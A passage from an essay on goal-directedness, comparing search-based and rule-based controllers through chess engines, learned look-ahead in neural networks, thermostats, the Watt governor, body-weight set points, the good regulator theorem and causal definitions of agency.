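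| Engine | Searches future moves | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero with 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

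Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so the network cannot have worked as a lookup table. But it compressed Stockfish imperfectly, and search still made the other engines much stronger. Search raised Leela's tournament rating by 440 points over the value network alone.

Ruoss and colleagues describe their system as playing without explicit search, meaning it does not work through sequences of future moves. Yet it evaluates every legal move by predicting its chance of winning with each, then plays the move with the highest chance. The system as a whole therefore meets the search-based definition, because it has candidates, scores them and chooses by score, just as the search machine does by looking one step ahead. The network itself only predicts the value of one move at a time.

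They also trained versions that predict Stockfish's move directly. These also pick the option with the highest number, but that number is the probability that Stockfish would play the move, not an estimate of how good the move is. In tests with smaller networks, the version that predicts moves solved 65.7 percent of the puzzles, and the version that scores them solved 83.3 percent. The scoring version had also learned from many more examples, and further tests with equal amounts of data indicated that this, rather than search, explained most of the gap.

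The lack of look-ahead sometimes showed in play. Stockfish's estimates were 100 percent for every position with a forced win, so the network could not distinguish a quick win from a slow one. In one game, a smaller version chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three, and nothing guaranteed that it would complete the longer one. Its objective had an attainable best value, and once several moves reached that value, the score gave no basis for choosing among them. To prevent the network from drifting, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all scored above 99 percent, so the games on Lichess included a little search.

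The compressed engine also seems to depend on familiar conditions. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the network's strength drops to near amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

### Look-ahead inside trained networks

A network might learn to search even if nobody designed it to. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which suggests moves directly from the current position. They removed the engine's usual search so that any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate set of internal values, called activations, for each square of the board.

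The researchers wanted positions that heuristics alone would probably not solve, so from 900,000 puzzles they kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player wins with a follow-up move. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the follow-up while choosing the first move.

Their main experiment altered the network's activations one square at a time. They changed each puzzle's position slightly so that the best move was different, recorded the activations there, and inserted those for a single square into the network while it processed the original puzzle. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the follow-up move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding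 that square, the square of the first move and the square they had changed in the position, the most sensitive of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle gave an average drop of only 0.55.

They also found a component that often carries information from the follow-up's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program to read the follow-up move from the network's activations. The program was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when they used a copy of the network with random parameters.

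The interventions are stronger evidence than the 92 percent figure. Disturbing the information about a future move changed the first move, so the network was using that information, not just containing it. However, Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, and their results were weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares. They also looked at only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. The search-based definition requires a system to score alternatives and choose among them, so following one line into the future does not meet it.

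An earlier model produced the Leela network's training data by exploring trees of future moves, and the network learned to imitate the results. The network apparently kept some of the look-ahead, whereas compiling the search machine removed every trace of its candidates and their scores. So knowing that a system was trained to imitate a search does not settle whether the system itself searches.

Look-ahead can also occur without determining the output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these experiments on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether the look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overridden. According to the subtitle, learned priors override it. A system could therefore contain something like a search and still act on learned priors. To meet the search-based definition, one has to show both that the system contains a search and that it acts on the result.

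There is stronger evidence of planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given a separate model for simulating the effects of its moves. Earlier work had shown that such agents behave as if they plan, but good heuristics could produce the same behavior. Bush and colleagues looked inside the network for concepts that would be useful for planning, and found that the agent forms plans there before carrying them out. They could steer the agent by altering these plans. An experimenter cannot do this to the rule machine, because it has no plan to alter.

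More recent evidence from language models is mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku which found that the model represents where a line of text should end up and uses this to shape the words leading there. The survey treats this as evidence for a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting, but the behavior spans only one line.

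A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of search. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines language models that learned a game on a three-by-three board through reinforcement learning. The strongest model writes out conditional plans, such as "if I play here, the opponent must play there", and then makes an optimal move. But its account of the board is often wrong, and it once claimed that only one square was empty when six were. The paper concludes that this fits reliance on features of the prompt better than internal search.

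In the paper's other example, the model planned to force a win by making the opponent block a square the opponent already occupied. Under the ordinary rules of noughts and crosses, both moves still open to the model lose, so either would have counted as optimal. The plan in the text therefore cannot explain why the model's move was optimal.

Depth is another uncertain sign of search. Ruoss and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed and found that small networks with two layers solved 54.7 percent of puzzles, while those with sixteen solved 81.3 percent. Increasing the depth to 32 layers brought no further gain. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports a link between depth and skill within a single network. More layers could allow more steps of look-ahead or better heuristics, and neither result shows which of the two improved.

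Demski ended *Selection vs Control* by suggesting that his distinction may be more between kinds of analysis than between kinds of object. That suggestion fits the chess networks better than the heated room. Anyone who reads the search machine's program can point to its list of candidates and their costs. Nobody wrote such a list for Leela's network, so researchers have to infer from their interventions whether a pattern of activations is a candidate move, a score or neither.

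## Represented targets and models inside regulators

A machine that never searches can still store the value it steers toward. A household thermostat does not compare actions, but it has a dial, and turning the dial from 20 to 21 makes the room warmer. The dial setting is a represented target, an internal state that stands for the goal and that the control process uses as such. If storing a target is enough to give a machine a goal, the thermostat has one. But it is not obvious that every regulator stores its target, or that a regulator needs to contain anything else, such as a model of what it regulates.

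### Where the setpoint is

The rule machine in the heated room receives x, the deviation from the setpoint, so something else has already subtracted the setpoint from the temperature. Suppose instead that the machine reads the temperature T from a thermometer, in steps of 0.01 degrees, and has to hold the room at 20. An engineer could build it in at least three ways:

- It stores a number s = 20 and outputs (s − T)/2, cut off at −1 and 1.
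- It outputs 10 − T/2, with the same limits.
- It looks up its output in the 403-line table described earlier, relabeled for readings from 18 to 22.

All three machines have the same policy, but they differ in what the owner must do to get a room at 21 degrees. In the machine that stores s, the owner changes that one number from 20 to 21. The machine that outputs 10 − T/2 doesn't contain the number 20, but changing the 10 to 10.5 has the same effect, so it stores its target in a simple code. No single part of the table holds the target, so the owner has to change 400 of the 401 lines between 18 and 22 and add 99 new ones for readings above 22.

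These cases suggest that, to have a represented target, a system must contain a state that someone can change without changing the rest of the mechanism, and that this change must move the outcome the system defends. A system defends an outcome if it adjusts its output to oppose whatever pushes the outcome away.

The word "defends" is needed to exclude equilibria that are not stored anywhere in the system. In the leaky room with the jammed heater, the temperature settles where heat gains equal losses, at ten degrees above the setpoint. The heater's power setting resembles a target in that raising it from 1 to 1.2 moves that temperature to twelve degrees above the setpoint. But if an open window doubles the rate of heat loss, the room drops to five degrees above the setpoint and the heater does not compensate.

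The change must also move the outcome by about the same amount whatever the disturbance. Turning the dial up by one degree meets this condition, because it raises the temperature by one degree whether the room loses heat, gains heat or does neither. Strengthening the rule machine's correction has a different effect in each room. When the room loses 0.2 degrees per step, the machine settles 0.4 degrees below its setpoint if it corrects half the deviation at each step, but only 0.2 degrees below if it corrects all of it. The same change lowers the temperature in a room that gains heat and makes no difference in a room that does neither, so the strength of the correction determines how closely the machine holds its level.

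If the thermometer starts to read one degree too low, the machine holds the room at 21, just as it would if its owner had turned the dial up one degree. Only the difference s − T affects the output, so nothing in the control loop distinguishes a higher target from a low reading. Other uses of the reading can distinguish them. For example, if the thermometer also drives a display, a miscalibration makes the display wrong, but turning the dial doesn't.

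### The Watt governor

James Watt's governor for steam engines is the best-known test case for whether a regulator has to represent anything. To keep the engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed, Watt adapted a device already used in windmills. A vertical spindle turns at a speed proportional to the flywheel's. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends swing outward and upward as the spindle speeds up, and a linkage connects them to the steam valve. If the engine runs too fast, the arms rise and partly close the valve, so the engine gets less steam and slows down. If it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

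In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor as an example of how a mind might work without representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that measures the engine's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, the computational governor measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and how far to move the valve, makes the adjustment and starts again. Watt's governor does the same job without these separate steps.

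Van Gelder gave four reasons for denying that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine. Bechtel answered each of them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

Van Gelder's first reason was that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the notion adds nothing to the explanation. Bechtel replied that an explanation invokes representation if it relies on one state standing in for another, even if it never uses the word. Watt added the arms because the flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly. The arms turn speed into an angle, which a linkage can use, and someone who doesn't see this doesn't understand the governor.

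Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation. Bechtel agreed, but pointed out that the governor has more than that, since the valve uses the angle as an indicator of speed. Van Gelder then denied that there was even a proper correlation, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. For Bechtel, the lag makes the angle at worst a slightly outdated representation. On his view, an instrument built to detect radiation leaks would represent leaks even if all its alarms were false.

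Van Gelder's fourth reason, which he considered the deepest, was that arm angle and engine speed continually determine each other. He thought this relationship too subtle to describe as representation, which he called "the wrong sort of conceptual tool". Bechtel saw no conflict between mutual influence and representation, because a state can stand in for something while also helping to change it.

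Bechtel has the stronger argument, at least for a modest notion of representation. The valve responds to the engine's speed only through the angle of the arms, and that angle can misrepresent the speed. If someone holds the arms up by hand, the valve closes however slowly the engine is turning, much as a candle can make McCarthy's thermostat register the wrong temperature for the room.

But both philosophers were discussing the current speed. Van Gelder's computational governor also contains a desired speed, and it is less clear where Watt's governor keeps one. For light arms of length L hinged on the axis of the spindle, the steady angle θ from the vertical satisfies cos θ = g/(Lω²), where ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the arms are half a meter long, they stand at 45 degrees when the spindle makes about 50 turns a minute. If the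 valve at this angle lets in just enough steam for the engine's normal load, the governor holds the spindle at that speed, but no part of it records the number. Gravity, the length of the arms, the shape of the linkage and the load determine the speed. If a heavier load requires the wider valve opening that corresponds to 40 degrees, the spindle settles at about 48 turns a minute.

Suppose an engineer adds a screw to the linkage, and one turn of it raises the angle that goes with each valve opening by five degrees. The spindle then settles at about 53 turns a minute under the normal load and about 50 under the heavier one. The screw meets the condition for a represented target because it changes the defended speed under both loads and leaves everything else as it was. Someone could produce the same effect without a screw by cutting and rewelding the linkage. Whether the governor represents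 its target therefore depends partly on how easily one part can be changed without changing the others.

The governor's arms stand in for the engine's speed and are supposed to match it. The screw sets the speed the engine is supposed to reach, rather than standing in for anything in the engine. So even if Bechtel is right that the governor represents how fast the engine is going, it doesn't follow that the governor also represents how fast the engine should go.

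### Set points and settling points

Physiologists disagree about whether the body stores a target for its weight. An average 45-year-old man in western Europe gains about half a kilogram a year, which implies that he takes in only about 0.3 percent more energy than he uses. Many people conclude from such figures that the body must contain a finely tuned controller. *Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011) compares this explanation with one that requires no target.

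In the set point model, which goes back to a 1953 proposal by Kennedy, fat tissue produces a signal that the brain compares with a target level of fatness. Any discrepancy changes how much the person eats or how much energy they use. Leptin, a hormone discovered in 1994 that fat cells produce and the brain detects, is a plausible candidate for this signal. People with mutations that disable leptin eat enormous amounts and become very obese.

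In the settling point model, body fat is like the water in a lake. Rain flows in at a rate that doesn't depend on the lake's depth, but water flows out faster when the lake is deeper. The level therefore settles where outflow equals inflow, and more rain makes it settle higher. Speakman and colleagues give the example of a person who weighs 70 kilograms and both eats and uses 12 megajoules a day. If the person cuts down to 9 megajoules, they lose weight, and because a lighter body uses less energy, their energy use eventually falls to 9 megajoules too. (If energy use were simply proportional to weight, this would happen at 52.5 kilograms.) When the person goes back to eating 12 megajoules, their weight climbs back to 70 kilograms. The body in this model has neither a target weight nor a signal from the fat, though an observer might think it had defended its old weight.

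Each model is hard to reconcile with some of the evidence. The set point model does not explain why obesity has become so much more common since the 1980s, or why people gain weight after marrying. Its defenders can reply that the set point has moved, but Speakman and colleagues object that a point that changes with marital status or television viewing "is not a 'set' point". The settling point model cannot easily explain the Minnesota Experiment of the 1940s, in which men of normal weight lost a quarter of their weight on a very low-calorie diet. Their weight leveled off, as the model predicts. If they had simply resumed their old eating habits when the restrictions ended, they would have drifted back to their old weight, but they gained weight so rapidly that they must have been overeating. There is also evidence that a dieter's resting energy use falls by more than the loss of tissue accounts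 for.

The objection that a set point must not move is partly about how the term is defined. A thermostat whose dial turns down automatically at night still has a represented target. *Fatness and fitness*, a 2016 evolutionary analysis, gives a reason to expect similar changes in animals, because the level of reserves at which an animal should start trying to gain more depends on the season and the food supply. A stronger objection is that if the only evidence that the set point has moved is a change in weight, then a set point can explain any weight, just as a utility function can be chosen to fit any policy.

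The Minnesota Experiment is good evidence that the body actively defends its weight, but a body can do this without storing a single target weight. In the dual intervention point model, which Speakman and colleagues find attractive, the body regulates weight strongly only above an upper limit or below a lower one, and weight drifts between them. Another model assumes no set point for weight. It adds up many influences on eating, some of which respond to what the person has eaten and some of which, such as the social setting, do not. When researchers doubled one of the unresponsive influences in a simulation, weight became unstable and then stabilized 7 percent higher, where the system maintained it. In 2023, *Models of body weight and fatness regulation*, by Speakman and Hall, listed seven competing models, and the experiments needed to decide between them were still lacking.

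Body temperature seems a better candidate for a stored target, since people usually keep it within a few tenths of a degree. Textbooks often describe a brain network that combines temperatures from all over the body, compares the result with a set point and adjusts the body's responses. Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, rejects this account and argues that separate loops control shivering, widening of the skin's blood vessels, shade-seeking and other responses. Each loop has its own sensors and pathways, and is triggered by its own combination of skin and core temperatures.

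The loops can work together without a coordinator because they all affect the same temperature. A room might have a heater that switches on below 19 degrees and an unconnected cooler that switches on above 21. The room stays near 19 in cold weather and near 21 in hot weather. Each threshold is a represented target for one device, but no state represents a target for the room. Neither device contains the number 20, though an observer might say that the system aims at it. Lowering the heater's threshold to 17 changes the room's temperature only in cold weather.

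Romanovsky reports that the body's temperature thresholds do shift separately. In shock caused by bacterial toxins, the temperature below which an animal generates extra heat falls by two degrees, while the temperature above which it sends more blood to the skin of its tail hardly changes. Critics reply that the animal has to keep its blood vessels narrow to maintain its blood pressure. Romanovsky answers that the thresholds have still moved independently, but the objection has some force, because a common reference value could have fallen by two degrees while the need to maintain blood pressure masked the skin's response. The anatomical evidence is stronger. Rats can still seek warmth or cold without an intact preoptic region, a part of the brain that their automatic responses depend on, and nobody has found a central coordinator.

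Romanovsky proposes replacing "set point" with "balance point", which does not suggest a stored reference. *The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018) presents the federation of independent loops as a consensus, but Cheung's *Thermoregulatory control remains controversial* describes three major models still in contention.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

The engineer William Powers, who developed a theory of behavior as the control of perception, proposed a way to find out what a system is controlling without opening it. His test, which he described in the 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, runs roughly as follows:

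1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Work out how much a disturbance would change that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable changes as much as expected, the system is not controlling it, so guess again.
4. If it changes much less, check that the system's own actions are opposing the disturbance, and that they stop doing so when the system can no longer sense the variable.

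Over 100 steps, a loss of 0.2 degrees per step would cool an uncontrolled room by 20 degrees. With the rule machine running, the room cools by only 0.4 degrees. If the experimenter then disconnects the thermometer, the machine stops opposing the heat loss. The room's temperature passes the test, and the machine's target is the level around which the machine opposes disturbances.

A lake passes the third step but not the fourth. If someone pours in extra water, the lake eventually returns to its old level, but only because deeper water flows out faster. The lake has no sensor to disconnect. The fourth step matters because the size of the response doesn't reliably separate the two kinds of system. A steady loss of d degrees per step leaves the rule machine 2d below its setpoint, and a change in rainfall also shifts a simple lake's level in proportion. For the dieter, the useful check is a record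 of food intake. In the settling point model, intake returns to 12 megajoules and stays there, while a person who actively defends their weight eats more than that until they have regained the lost weight.

The test cannot show whether a system stores its target. The three versions of the rule machine respond alike to every disturbance of the room and to the loss of the thermometer, so all of them, including the table, test as having a target of 20 degrees. To find out that one has a dial, the experimenter has to intervene inside the machine and look for a part that moves the target. Powers believed that organisms contain reference signals, which higher levels of control adjust. His test supports the claim that organisms control certain variables, but the claim about reference signals needs separate evidence.

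### What the good regulator theorem proves

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that a regulator needs a model of the system it regulates as well as a target. They thought their theorem made model-making necessary rather than optional, and that it applied to the brain as much as to an air traffic controller.

The theorem concerns three sets: events S in the system, responses R by the regulator, and outcomes Z. An event s and a response r determine an outcome z = ψ(r, s). The probabilities of the events in S are fixed, and the regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each event. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

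Suppose the weather changes a room's temperature by −1, 0 or 1 degree with equal probability. A regulator can cool the room by one degree, do nothing, or warm it by one degree with either the left radiator or the right. If it always does nothing, the three outcomes are equally likely and their entropy is about 1.58 bits. If it cancels every change, the temperature always stays the same and the entropy is 0 bits.

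The proof rests on the lemma that all the responses an optimal regulator gives to the same event must lead to the same outcome. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes gave response r₁ and sometimes r₂ to the same event s, and that these led to different outcomes. Moving a little probability from one response to the other, in the right direction, would make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal. This would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal.

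A designer can therefore keep only one of those responses for each event without loss. This gives a mapping h from S to R, which assigns exactly one response to each event. For example, when the weather cools the room, a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between the two radiators is optimal, but one that always uses the left radiator is just as good and simpler. Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always has such a mapping. They call this mapping a model.

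This result is much weaker than their title suggests. It doesn't cover every good regulator, since the one that tosses a coin is also optimal. Conant and Ashby acknowledged this and called such regulators "unnecessarily complex". More importantly, "model" here means only that the response is a function of what happens in the system. The rule machine's formula is a model in this sense, and so is a constant response. If the room's insulation is so good that the weather makes no difference, doing nothing is optimal whatever the weather, and the mapping from weather to response contains no information about the weather.

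The theorem also concerns only what the regulator does, so it does not imply that anything inside the regulator predicts the weather or stores a description of the room. It does not require a target either. If a powerful heater kept the room exactly five degrees too warm in all weather, the room's temperature would have zero entropy and the heater would count as perfectly successful. Conant and Ashby mentioned that success could instead be defined by a set of good outcomes, but they chose entropy for the proof.

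Conant and Ashby openly acknowledged that "model" can have many meanings, and even remarked that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim true, including the one in their title. But their conclusion that the brain must build models of its environment requires a richer meaning of "model" than the one used in their proof.

Their distinction between responding to errors and responding to causes gives a better reason to look for models. A thermostat is error-controlled, because it acts only after the temperature is wrong. A cow also responds to the causes of error. When ice-cold air blows past it, its skin detects the cold and its body produces more heat in advance, so the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. A regulator that acts before there is an error must have a built-in or learned relation between the cause and the correction needed.

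### The internal model principle

In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (1976), the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham considered linear systems in which the controller eliminates the error in the long run despite lasting disturbances, and still does so if the properties of the controlled system change slightly. They proved that such a controller must use feedback of the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

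In the room that loses 0.2 degrees per step, the rule machine fails this standard because it settles at x = −0.4. An engineer can fix it by adding a memory, m. The output becomes −x/2 + m, and after each step the machine reduces m by a tenth of x, so m grows while the room is too cold. If x and m both start at 0, the deviation reaches −0.33 after three steps and then shrinks toward 0, while m approaches 0.2, the heat the room loses per step. If the loss later changes to 0.3, m moves to 0.3 as well.

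A steady loss is the output of a very simple process, a constant number. The memory reproduces that process because m stays constant whenever the error is zero. If the loss rose and fell daily, this kind of memory would always lag a little behind, and the controller would need an internal oscillation with a one-day period to eliminate the error.

This is a more substantial sense of "model" than Conant and Ashby's, but it is a model of the disturbance, not of the target, so overwriting m has a different effect from turning the dial. After someone overwrites m, the temperature drifts and then returns to the setpoint as feedback corrects m. Turning the dial moves the temperature to the new setpoint, where it stays.

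The principle also applies only to controllers that meet its demanding standard. If a room 0.4 degrees too cold is acceptable, the rule machine, which has no memory, is good enough. An engineer who is sure the loss will stay at 0.2 can add 0.2 to the output, which removes the error unless the loss changes.

### Models that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers every good regulator among deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. The theorem is this general because they treat a model as an observer's interpretation of a system's states. They place their work in the tradition of Dennett's intentional stance.

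McCarthy's thermostat switches its furnace on at 19 degrees and off at 21. It is a convenient example if the furnace's switch counts as part of the thermostat. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heat is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off.

The observer first chooses a "good set" of acceptable situations, here those with the room between 19 and 21 degrees. A regulating set is a non-empty collection of situations within the good set that the system never leaves once inside. This system cycles through four situations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. Virgo and colleagues call a system a good regulator if it has a regulating set.

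The observer can then read beliefs off the regulating set. When the switch is on, the regulating set contains only 19 and 20 degrees, so the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20. When the switch is off, it believes that the room is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. If the switch is on and the next reading is 21, the switch turns off, and the new belief allows for 21. If the next reading is 20, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 20, but the thermostat still believes "19 or 20" because its switch is still on. Virgo and colleagues permit such forgetting as long as the new belief includes every possibility that the evidence leaves open.

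Their theorem states that a system is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set, if and only if the beliefs defined this way are consistent and always imply that the system's goal is satisfied. The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set, sorted by the machine's states.

Virgo and colleagues stress that the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief about the door never changes, and they see little reason to take this interpretation seriously. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Many robots and organisms lie in between, relying partly on their internal states and partly on the way their bodies and surroundings behave. This explains how a robot can succeed at a task although nobody can find a model inside it. (Theorems about agents that succeed at many different goals aim to show that they need more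 than a trivial model.)

The goal in this theorem comes entirely from the observer. The thermostat would be an equally good regulator if the observer had chosen 15 to 25 degrees as the good set, because that range contains the same four situations. Even the heat maximizer counts as a good regulator if the good set is "no colder than the setpoint". Once the room has reached the setpoint, the machine only makes it hotter, so the room never leaves the good set, and a single unchanging belief is enough. Virgo and colleagues point out that the system's behavior limits the observer's choice, because it determines which sets the system never leaves. But their theorem does not show whether the system stores a target or would stop at one.

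### Targets in regulators and maximizers

A regulator can work with or without a represented target. The rule machine has one when it is built with a dial, but not when it is built with a table. The search machine, which is both a regulator and a maximizer, has one if it reads an ordinary thermometer. Its cost is then (T + u − 20)² + u², and changing the 20 to 21 makes it hold the room at 21. A represented target therefore cannot separate regulators from maximizers.

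The heat maximizer has no such target, because it would not oppose further warming at any temperature. It can still store an objective. If it scores each candidate action by multiplying the next temperature by a stored number, 1, then changing that number to −1 makes it cool the room as fast as it can. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, every maximizer stores an objective of this kind. But storing an objective does not make a system a maximizer, since a thermostat with a dial stores its target temperature but has no scores to compare. On a behavioral definition, a table of the best chess moves can be a maximizer even though it stores no objective.

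We can learn more from what a machine stores about whether its goal is open-ended than about whether it uses search. We can tell from a stored setpoint, even one of 1,000 degrees, where a heater would stop, but we have no reason to expect it to stop if it instead stores an instruction to prefer higher temperatures. In either case, an engineer could change its goal by rewriting one number, which is not possible with a heater that runs on a lookup table.

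## Generality across environments

Generality is success at the same goal across many environments, including ones where the same actions have different effects. A machine can store the right target and still fail if its surroundings change what its actions do. People tend to expect generality of maximizers but not of regulators, because a machine that chooses actions for their effects should choose differently when those effects change.

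### A heater wired backwards

Suppose an electrician reverses the heater in the example room, so that positive outputs cool and negative outputs heat. A deviation x now becomes x − u instead of x + u. At x = 1 the rule machine still outputs −0.5, which raises the deviation to 1.5. It then outputs −0.75, which raises the deviation to 2.25. After that its output stays at the limit of −1, and the room gets a degree hotter at every step.

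The search machine does no better if it still predicts the next deviation as x + u. It compares actions at every step, but it predicts effects they no longer have, so it calculates that −0.5 is the best output and produces it. If an engineer changes the prediction to x − u, the best output becomes x/2, and the room's deviation goes to 0.5 and then 0.25.

A machine could also correct its own prediction. Suppose it predicts x + ku, where k is the number of degrees by which one unit of output warms the room, and k starts at 1. At x = 1 it outputs −0.5 and predicts 0.5, but the thermometer shows 1.5. An output of −0.5 warmed the room by half a degree, so k must be −1. With k corrected, the machine outputs 0.75 at the next step, and the room starts to cool.

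| Machine in the reversed room | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule machine | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Search machine, model not corrected | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Search machine, model corrected beforehand | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Search machine that corrects its own model | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Search alone therefore gives no generality, and it isn't necessary for generality either. When k is 1 or −1, the best output is −kx/2, so a machine that estimates k and applies this formula matches the last row of the table without comparing any outputs. Both self-correcting machines succeed because they store an estimate of what their outputs do and use evidence to revise it.

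In a real room, a draft might cause one bad prediction, so a machine should not abandon its model at the first surprise. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) describes a controller that keeps a weighted mixture of candidate systems and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It treats its own past actions as interventions, so it learns from the response to an action but not from having chosen it. Suppose the normal model starts with 99 times the weight of the reversed one, and each reading is ten times as probable under the reversed model. After two readings the weights are about equal, and after three the reversed model leads by about ten to one. However, a machine that outputs 0 at the setpoint learns nothing about its heater, because both models predict the same temperature.

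In a normally wired room, the self-correcting search machine and the rule machine would produce the same outputs forever. Their policies differ because the machines would respond differently if an output of −0.5 ever warmed the room. An observer may therefore learn nothing about a machine's generality from a record of its behavior, and has to change the room or work out from the program what would happen. But any two machines with the same policy are equally general. For example, the rule machine and the uncorrected search machine fail under the same conditions.

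Generality also comes in degrees, and the rule machine has some. If one unit of output warms the room by k degrees, the machine multiplies any deviation within its limits by 1 − k/2 at each step, so the deviation shrinks for every k between 0 and 4. With a heater three times as strong as expected, a deviation of 1 becomes −0.5 and then 0.25. Negative feedback can still work when an action is much stronger than expected, but it fails when the action has the opposite effect.

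The reversed room also distinguishes the heat maximizer from a heater jammed at 1. Both cool the room at first. If the heat maximizer corrects its model, it switches to −1 and the room warms again, while the jammed heater keeps cooling it.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents by this kind of adaptation. A system is an agent if it would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

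Their simplest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can try to go left or right. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. Trying to go right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and trying to go left with probability 0.3. If the ice becomes slippery enough that the mouse ends up on the wrong side with probability 0.75, these two figures swap. A mouse that has learned about the change from repeated trials will set off to the left.

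Kenton and colleagues developed this idea into a procedure for finding agents by experiment. For each variable in a causal model, they add a second variable that represents its mechanism, the way it depends on its causes. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the rule behind the mouse's choices changes too. The procedure can also distinguish goals from means, which the measure developed by MacDermott and colleagues could not do. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese. The proof that the procedure works assumes that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make every change the procedure requires.

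They apply the definition to a thermostat whose heater now cools the room. The installed thermostat is not an agent, because it does not adapt. But designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Similarly, most policies that AI systems learn by trial and error usually stay fixed after training, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

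Whether the designer's adaptation counts depends on what we want to explain. The designer's adaptation helps explain why thermostats heat cold rooms and not warm ones. It doesn't help predict what an installed thermostat will do tonight if an electrician has reversed its heater, unless the designer is there to fix it. Counting the designer also makes almost any artifact part of an agent. This would include a bottle cap, because its designer would have shaped it differently if bottles had a different shape, and even the rock, if someone chose it to block the pipe. The designer's adaptation therefore should not count when we compare the machines themselves. Kenton and colleagues allow for both answers, and they consider it important that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

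The definition clearly classifies the thermostat, which Orseau and colleagues had placed near the boundary between agents and devices. Kenton and colleagues objected that the earlier test is based only on a system's actual behavior, and so may mistake a lucky rock for an agent. But their results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the procedure will identify the mouse's goal as its position.

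By this definition, the self-correcting versions of the rule machine, the search machine and the heat maximizer are all agents, while the versions with fixed rules or models are not. The definition therefore does not separate regulators from maximizers, because a regulator can adapt to a reversed heater and a machine that compares every available action may fail to adapt.

### Recovering a causal model from decisions

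The self-correcting machines store an estimate of their heater's effect because someone designed them to. Two theorems suggest that any sufficiently general system must have learned something similar, however it works.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a system that makes a single decision in an environment with finitely many variables. A causal model of the environment specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

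- The decision affects the utility of the outcome but does not change the environment.
- No single decision is best whatever the environment is like.
- The experimenter knows the utility function.
- The system knows how the experimenter has altered the environment, and it decides optimally after every "local" alteration and every random mixture of them. An alteration is local if it sets or shifts a variable without depending on the others.

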